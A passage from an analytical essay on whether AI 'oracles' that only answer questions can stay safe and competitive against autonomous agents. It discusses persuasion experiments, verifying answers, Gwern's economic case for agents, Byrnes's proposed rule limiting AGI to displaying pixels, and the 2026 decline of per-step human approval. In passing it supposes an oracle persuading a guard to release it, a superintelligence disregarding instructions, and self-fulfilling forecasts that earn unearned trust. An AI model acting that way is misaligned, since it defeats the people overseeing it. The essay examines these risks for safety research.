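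An oracle's users are thus closer to the people in the open conversations than to those in the eight-week experiment. But changing a stranger's rating of a policy is far easier than persuading a trained guard to release a dangerous machine. The researchers in these experiments had also told the AI to persuade, so the results are evidence of an ability, not a motive. They also give some support for restricting what an oracle may write. Short answers removed the models' advantage over the best humans, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A superintelligence with a goal of its own might not obey such an instruction, but a limit on length is easy to enforce from outside.

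### Whether people can check the answers

Bostrom's easy cases are problems whose solutions are far easier to verify than to find. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems of this kind. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed a day later. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Lean checks every step against the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how clever or hostile the prover was. Mathematicians only need to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved.

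No program can do this for the FAQ's cancer cure, which needs trials in patients. Advice about strategy is harder still, since nobody can replay the same year to compare two strategies. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a partial remedy for cases where there are several options to choose from. A funder who asks which research project will succeed can fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice does.

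Checking can even make matters worse when a forecast influences events. If the oracle gives a bank a 99 per cent chance of collapsing and the bank collapses, anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome will trust the oracle more the next time, even if the forecast caused the collapse. Checking also doesn't prevent misuse, because a thief who asks how to break a bank's encryption can test the answer too.

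## The reply that competition turns tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), Gwern argues that people would abandon an oracle even if its answers were always honest and easy to check. He expects users of agents to outcompete users of tools because agents get more done, and he expects agents to be better even at answering questions. If he is right, the twenty-first team in Alexander's FAQ has good business reasons to be careless.

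### The human bottleneck

The economic claim starts from the premise that customers put up with a tool only until a machine can do the whole job. Gwern writes that an investor wants a machine that makes money, not excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving.

A tool also needs a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves or carries out each step, and people are slow. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

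1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This factor stays below 1/h however large s gets. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so h = 0.5 and no improvement to the program can more than double the speed.

The pressure to remove the person grows as the program improves. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person. Removing the person doubles the speed. If engineers make the program ten times faster, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the person and 0.1 without, so removing the person makes it eleven times faster. If they make the program a hundred times faster, removing the person makes the decision 101 times faster. A firm might accept many extra mistakes for that speed. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned.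 Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable.

By the same formula, the pressure is weak when human review takes up little of the total time. If a doctor spends a day considering a tool's proposal for a new drug and the trials take six years, removing the doctor speeds things up by about 0.05 per cent, because an agent would have to wait for the trials too.

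People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs, but still helped a great deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. The humans now mainly prepare openings. Chess favours the machine here because the whole position is on the board, whereas a doctor or a manager may know things that nobody has told the program.

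Commercial pressure can turn an existing tool into an agent. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for both the immediate and later results of its actions. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Gwern suspects something similar of Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, since Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and revenue. He calls it a "secret agent", which stretches the word "agent" because the goal is Google's and is not represented in the route planner. YouTube is a better example, since its new system did better by changing what people watched.

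Drexler disagrees with the economic claim. His 2019 report, as Gwern summarises it, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Bostrom had already doubted this in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes. He argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. The success of language models supports Bostrom's argument, because companies now adapt one general model to thousands of jobs.

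But Drexler can give up narrowness and keep the more important part of his position. A program that fixes a software fault, hands over the result and stops is performing a bounded service, even if nobody approved each step. Amdahl's law gives a firm a reason to let that program work unattended, but not to give it an open-ended goal that outlasts the job. The economic claim is therefore a much stronger objection to Karnofsky's tool, which leaves every action to its user, than to Drexler's services.

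### Why an agent might answer better

Gwern also argues that a tool would not think as well as an agent, because learning and reasoning themselves involve decisions, such as which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. A system that makes these decisions well can learn more from less data and computation.

Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within a kilogram, the load at which a new kind of beam breaks. The load is somewhere between zero and one tonne, so a kilogram is 0.001 of the range. Each test uses up a beam and shows only whether it held.

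- **Random loads:** The breaking point lies between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that broke. After n tests this gap is about 2/n tonnes wide on average, so the engineer needs on the order of 1,000 beams.
- **Chosen loads:** The engineer tests half a tonne first, and then always tests the middle of the remaining gap. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests divide it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves just under a kilogram.

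Gwern cites a result from the literature on active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from. Reaching an error of ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. This saving is very large, though it is smaller for messier problems.

Yet a tool could get nearly all of this benefit. It could display "next, try 0.75 tonnes", and the engineer would still need only ten beams. Karnofsky had already suggested that his tool could recommend collecting more data. If a person carries out the tests, the engineer learns the same thing a little later, so in this case the claim about intelligence becomes the economic claim about speed again.

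This stops working when a system needs millions of trials. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in human games of Go. Gwern says that playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly by letting it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Nobody could have played that many games for it by hand. Gwern's other example is a robot arm. A recording of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording would have nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came and improve.

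Learning only from human examples also leaves dangerous gaps in a tool's training. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work don't show what happens after one. A tool that is safe in the sense of having no goals can therefore still be very unsafe, because it has learned nothing about situations outside routine use.

Gwern uses "agency" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine most closely. Such choices give a system no power over anything outside the computer. AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board, and developers could train a system that way and then use it only to answer questions. The evidence that agency improves answers is strongest for these contained kinds of agency, which are also the least alarming. But Gwern extends the argument to systems that search the Internet for useful data or learn from their users'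 reactions, where the danger is more obvious.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to take no actions except communicating, and then it is a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it can match the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. So

performance of the best agent ≥ performance of the best tool

Gwern states two assumptions, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. He also allows that the two sides might be equal in intelligence. The proof doesn't account for cost, and he concedes elsewhere that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. On a fixed budget, a company's best tool might therefore beat its best agent.

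The proof is also not about safety. It compares the best members of two groups, one of which contains the other. By the same reasoning, the most harmful agent is at least as harmful as the most harmful tool. An agent could behave like a tool, but training won't necessarily produce one that does.

### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) challenged the idea that greater intelligence has to come from agency. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, and the forklift needs no goals of its own. Barak thought a language model could similarly supply intelligence without having goals of its own. Its developers use most of their computing power to train it to predict the next piece of a text. They then use a small amount of further training and instructions to turn the predictor into a chatbot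 or an agent that trades stocks.

He put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9 per cent. Training requires a huge number of small adjustments, he argued, and a system that had to act and wait for a reward before each one could never make them all. Learning from a fixed collection of text takes much less computation. This is a direct answer to Gwern's claim about intelligence, at least if computing budgets matter.

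Barak agreed that people would build agents, and he did not think tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he concluded that if many agents get their intelligence from the same kind of forklift, a world of competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He added that such a world might not be safer.

However, the share of computation spent on a stage of training doesn't measure how much that stage adds to a system's ability. A small amount of extra training may make the difference between a system that can describe a plan and one that can carry it out. Barak's figure also dates from May 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning and programming. He was right about where language models got their broad knowledge, but that doesn't show that a pure predictor would remain competitive.

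### A rule about pixels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that agents would have an economic advantage, but argued that this was no reason to give up on oracles. However safe a system people learn to build, he argued, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids side effects will get less done than one that ignores them. People will therefore have to agree at some point not to build the next, less safe system, and they might as well stop at oracles, which could already supply most of the benefits.

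Byrnes thought that stopping there would make agreement easier. He proposed a rule that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's) may only display pixels on a screen. An outside auditor would have some chance of checking compliance with that rule, whereas a rule allowing agents with a "low enough" impact would lead to endless arguments. He also hoped that the rule would be technically harder to break, because a rogue employee could delete the code that makes an agent ask permission, but turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work. If Yudkowsky is right about the single line of code, it might not take much more.

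Byrnes assumed that researchers had already made oracles honest, and he admitted that enforcing the rule everywhere and forever would be hard. One commenter pointed out that a company upgrading its systems gradually would insist at every step that they were still narrow AI, especially if its rivals were upgrading too. Another asked whether an assistant like Siri would count as an agent if it could call a hospital on request, and Byrnes said that it would. By that standard, some ordinary consumer products would be agents. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

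His main argument still holds despite these problems. Gwern shows that building agents is tempting, but people sometimes agree to resist temptations, and any other safety measure that burdens developers will also need an agreement. Byrnes lacked a rule that forbids the dangerous systems without also forbidding the useful ones that companies already sell.

### What companies built after 2022

ChatGPT was close to an oracle when OpenAI released it in late 2022, since it only answered questions in text. Over the next three years, developers let such models search the web, run programs and operate other software, and used reinforcement learning to make them better at long tasks. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes this to customer demand and excited investors. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

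At OpenAI, the change took about a year. According to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained its staff's usual AI tool for several months after the release of Codex, an agent that writes and runs code. Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that by June 2026 Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text that OpenAI employees got from the two systems. Agents generate a lot of text while they work, so the figure exaggerates their share of the tasks, but employees had clearly shifted towards using them.

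OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents at the company complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI noted in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Performance was also uneven, with agents failing 75 per cent of the complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement.

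The computing power available to agents also grew quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the world's capacity to run them rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026). These figures measure what the chips could do rather than what people used them for.

The best data on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users tended to watch the agent and step in when something went wrong. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may reflect users discovering the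 setting they preferred.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that users no longer have to approve each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic said that the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did. This looks a lot like advanced chess, with the human reviewer now missing things that a machine catches. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, but it is plausible, because people who approve many requests in a row probably stop reading them carefully.

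People were still involved, though. In October, about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents still needed human help or ended in failure. Anthropic concluded from its study that users gave its agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Most of the activity was also in software development, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Software is an unusually easy place to start because programmers can test an agent's work within minutes and undo most mistakes.

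Some people want to keep the bottleneck. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that companies can delegate every well-defined task to AI and still need people for the vaguer work in between. He thinks this is good because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control without approving every step. He would regulate the closed loop in which AI improves itself with no human involved. This is narrower than Byrnes's rule about pixels and would not restrict today's products.

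Some leaders of the companies that build agents want restraint too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Under a simple version of the economic claim, we would not expect such appeals from companies that profit from agents. But the appeals may not lead to an agreement, and both men were more concerned with how fast AI advances than with whether it takes the form of agents or tools.

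### Whether tools could have competed

Gwern predicted that companies would turn tools into agents, and they did, but this doesn't prove that tools could not have competed. Companies may build agents because agents are better, because investors like the idea, or because each company expects the others to do it. Any of these reasons would lead to the same outcome. A fair test would need a company that invested as heavily in tools as its rivals did in agents, and none of the leading companies did that.

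The closest thing to a measurement of the advantage comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show how fast the company would have moved if its researchers had used equally capable models that only gave advice.

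Mathematics offers some evidence for the other side. A model that reasons about a problem for hours and then prints a proof has made many choices about what to try, as Gwern's claim about intelligence would suggest, but its output is still only an answer. An oracle may lose very little by being limited to answers in work like that, though it probably loses a lot in trading or running a computer network.

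Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same model the same jobs twice, once with a person approving every action and once without, and comparing the time, cost and errors. The size of the difference matters for Byrnes's proposal because companies might keep an agreement that reduced their output by 5 per cent, but would be under great pressure to break one that reduced it by 90 per cent.
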